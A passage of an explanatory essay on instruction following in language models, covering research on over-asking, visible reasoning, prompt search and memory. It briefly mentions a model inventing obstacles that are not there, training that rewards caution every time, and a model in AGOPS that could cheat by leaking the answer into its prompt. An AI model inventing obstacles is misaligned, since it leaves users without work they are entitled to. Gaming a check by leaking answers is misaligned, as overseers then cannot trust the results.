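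Rewarding models for asking questions can also lead them to ask too many. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) deducts points from a model's score for each turn. The model K2-Think V2 worked out what users meant fairly often, but it took so many turns that its total score was strongly negative. Changes to the prompt made some models more efficient and others better at working out the user's intention. Developers can therefore influence how often a model asks questions without retraining it, but getting it to ask in the right cases is harder.

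### Told to answer directly

Developers have trained many models to reason before answering, and that habit can conflict with an instruction. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with their reasoning mode switched off or set to its minimum, and looked for reasoning steps in the visible reply. One step was enough to count as reasoning, so the results show whether a model reasoned visibly but not how much.

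The open-ended questions were all mathematics problems, and 99.7% of replies to them contained visible reasoning. Adding the instruction "Give the final answer directly without any reasoning" lowered this to 62%. It lowered the rate from 46% to 5% on multiple-choice questions and from 5% to 0.1% on yes-or-no questions. The models could evidently follow the instruction, but how often they did depended on the type of question.

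Easier questions don't fully explain this. Lei and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B on multiple-choice mathematics questions and on the same questions rewritten in two other forms. The model reasoned visibly 37% of the time when it only had to say whether a proposed answer was right, 87% when the questions were multiple-choice, and 90% when they were open-ended.

Visible reasoning is more than a habit, because it helps models answer some questions correctly. For the four models with published averages, the strict instruction to give only the answer left accuracy on yes-or-no questions at 84%, but lowered it from 78% to 73% on multiple-choice questions and from 84% to 72% on open-ended ones. Forcing the reply to begin with the answer lowered accuracy on open-ended questions to 33%. A person told to give only the answer can still use scratch paper, but a model with no hidden reasoning has to do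 its working in the reply, so following the instruction makes it more likely to get hard problems wrong.

The analyst may face the same choice if she wants a single figure for the project's total delay and the model has to add it up from several chapters. Asking for "just the number" may get her a wrong one. She would do better to let the model show its working and put the total on the last line, or to switch on hidden reasoning.

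Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026) report in *Inverse IFEval* that models often struggle with instructions that go against the standard patterns they learned in post-training. Like pretraining, post-training can thus make unusual requests harder for models to follow, even as it makes them better at typical ones.

### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers can also look for an instruction in a model's internal state, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (2025) gave Mistral and Llama models the same questions with and without one sentence telling them to reason step by step. A simple classifier could use these numbers to identify almost perfectly which version a model had read. The instruction therefore leaves a clear trace, but any 15 extra tokens might do the same, and a trace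 doesn't show that the model will act on the instruction.

In *Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing*, Waldis, Choshen and colleagues (2026) used five tasks in which a model makes a binary judgment about a text. They measured how much information relevant to the judgment was present in the model's internal state. This information changed substantially with the instruction while the model was producing its answer, but hardly changed while it was reading the text. The information present during reading was also only weakly related to the model's answers. This suggests that an instruction mainly affects how a model uses what it has read. The analyst's model could take in the heading "Confidential, HR only" equally well under either of two prompts but let it affect the summary under only one of them.

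Scoring can make a similar separation without examining the model's internals. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026) counts an answer as following the instruction if it is the right type of answer, even if it is wrong. If the instruction is to name a country's capital, naming the wrong city passes and describing the country fails. Most of the models tested passed more than half the time on most tasks. The paper describes this as high accuracy, but if a model passed only slightly more than half the time, a user would still have to ask again almost half the time.

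If researchers could find the part of the internal state that makes a model obey, they might be able to strengthen it. *Who is In Charge?* describes an attempt to make models prioritise the developer's instructions over the user's by adding a fixed set of numbers to the internal state. This strengthened whichever instruction the model already seemed to favour. Adding random numbers also raised compliance, so higher compliance is weak evidence that researchers have found where a model represents an instruction's authority.

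### Searching for better prompts

Automatic prompt search treats the prompt's wording as the cause of failure and tries to improve it. In an early method called APE, a language model writes many candidate prompts, and a program tests them on examples with known answers and keeps the best one. GEPA, a more recent method, also uses written feedback, such as error messages from a failed program, to revise and combine prompts over several rounds.

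Such a search can fix poor wording and find requirements that apply to a whole type of task, but it can't find out that this manager has already read the chapter on costs. In *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization*, Richter, Ghamizi and Papadakis (2026) tested incomplete requests in mathematics, medicine and programming. Leaving out information lowered performance by up to 95.3% compared with complete prompts, and existing methods of prompt search recovered hardly any of the loss.

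This agrees with the earlier estimate that rewording corrects only about one in five failed answers to clear questions. A small gain may still be worthwhile for a company that sends the same prompt thousands of times, but the analyst has one report and no reference summaries to test prompts against.

Richter, Ghamizi and Papadakis's method, AGOPS, searches for advice to give users rather than for a better prompt. Someone who wants a function that removes duplicates from a list may forget to say that the remaining items must keep their order. A guideline for programming tasks can remind her to state whether order matters, which general advice to "be specific" won't do.

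To find such guidelines, AGOPS starts with past tasks and their correct answers. One model plays the user, reading the incomplete request, the correct answer and a draft guideline, then writing a fuller prompt. A second model tries to solve the task from that prompt alone. GEPA then revises the guideline based on how well this worked, and the cycle repeats.

The first model could cheat by copying the answer into the prompt, so AGOPS measures how much of the answer it gives away. The program breaks the texts into short runs of characters and calculates:

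leakage = answer runs that are in the new prompt but not in the request ÷ answer runs that are not in the request

If the answer contains 200 runs that are not in the request, and 30 of them appear in the new prompt, the leakage is 0.15. AGOPS rejects prompts whose leakage is above a set limit. Richter, Ghamizi and Papadakis admit that this check misses reworded answers, so they also tell the first model not to rephrase the answer, and they reject prompts that contain phrases such as "The final answer is".

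With the guidelines, performance rose by between 15.5% and 81.7% on average. Giving the guidelines to the model that had to solve the task, to guide its questions, also helped. In that setup, success on incomplete programming tasks rose by about 33 percentage points, and accuracy on incomplete mathematics problems rose by 14 points after ten turns. These large gains confirm that missing content causes many of the failures that people blame on wording.

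Real users would probably gain less, because a model that has seen the correct answer can identify exactly which details matter, while a person may not have decided whether order is important. Users also have to be willing to follow the advice. The programming guideline has seven headings, from dependencies to error handling, and filling in a list like that for a short summary could easily take longer than the three minutes it takes to reject a bad summary.

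### Memory and standing instructions

Saving information spares the user from typing it again. ChatGPT's memory can retain facts about a person, and coding agents can read a project file that contains, for example, a list of the team's libraries and instructions for running its tests. These remedies supply missing information, as long as it stays the same between requests. They can also turn a custom into a stated rule, such as "never mention sick leave in summaries".

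Memory therefore suits what Collins called relational tacit knowledge, which a person could write down but usually doesn't. If the analyst saves the fact that her manager reads on his phone, leaving it out of her instructions will no longer affect her summaries. But memory doesn't include the fact that he read the chapter on costs this morning. The examples OpenAI chose don't measure how much memory helps.

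Other text in the prompt can also make a model less likely to follow a saved instruction. In *Position, Role or Label?*, the operator is the company or person that runs an agent, and its policy comes before the user's request. When the two conflicted and the prompt contained little else, OpenAI's gpt-oss models followed the operator in 76% to 85% of cases. When the same instructions appeared in realistic text, including an operator prompt of about 200 words, the models did so in only 46% to 70% of cases. One possible reason is that the policy was now a single sentence in the middle of a long prompt, much like a rule in a project file.

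A project file may also ask for one style of programming when hundreds of existing files use another. The agent then reads one instruction and many contrary examples, much like the models that were told to write "USA" and saw "EU". Camassa and Shiller's experiment used replies in a conversation, so we can't assume that files have the same effect. A team could check by giving an agent the same task twice, once with the old files and once with a few of them converted to the new style.

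Each line in such a file also adds a constraint, so saving everything that was ever useful would bring back the problem of long lists.

### The cost of reading too literally or too liberally

Even with the best prompt, a developer has to decide how far a model should go beyond a user's words. Anthropic's constitution treats reading a request too literally and reading it too freely as separate errors, while OpenAI's Model Spec puts more weight on the consequences of a misunderstanding. Anthropic's prompting guide advises users on how to word a request. All three leave the model to judge what the user probably wants.

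The costs of the two errors show how sure the model should be. Let *q* be the chance that the user wants more than she literally asked for, *a* the cost of giving her too little and *b* the cost of doing too much. The more liberal reading costs less on average when *q* × *a* is greater than (1 − *q*) × *b*, which is the same as

*q* > *b* / (*a* + *b*)

Suppose a user asks for suggested changes to a document. If she wanted the model to make the changes but it only lists them, asking again takes her a minute. If she wanted a list but the model edits the document, she may need four minutes to find and undo the edits. The model should therefore edit only if the probability that she wants it to is above 80%. Now suppose an analyst might like a line about the budget at the end of her summary. Deleting an unwanted line takes ten seconds and asking for a missing one takes a minute, so the model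 should add the line if the probability that she wants it is above about 14%.

A developer can move this threshold through training or a standing instruction, but doing so reduces one kind of error and increases the other. An instruction can also add errors without removing any, as DeepSeek R1's invented obstacles show. To make fewer errors of both kinds, a model has to get better at telling the cases apart, for example by recognising that a couch needs a car but a lamp doesn't. Training on paired cases like these could reward that skill directly, whereas training on examples in which the hidden requirement always applies would also reward a model for being cautious every time.
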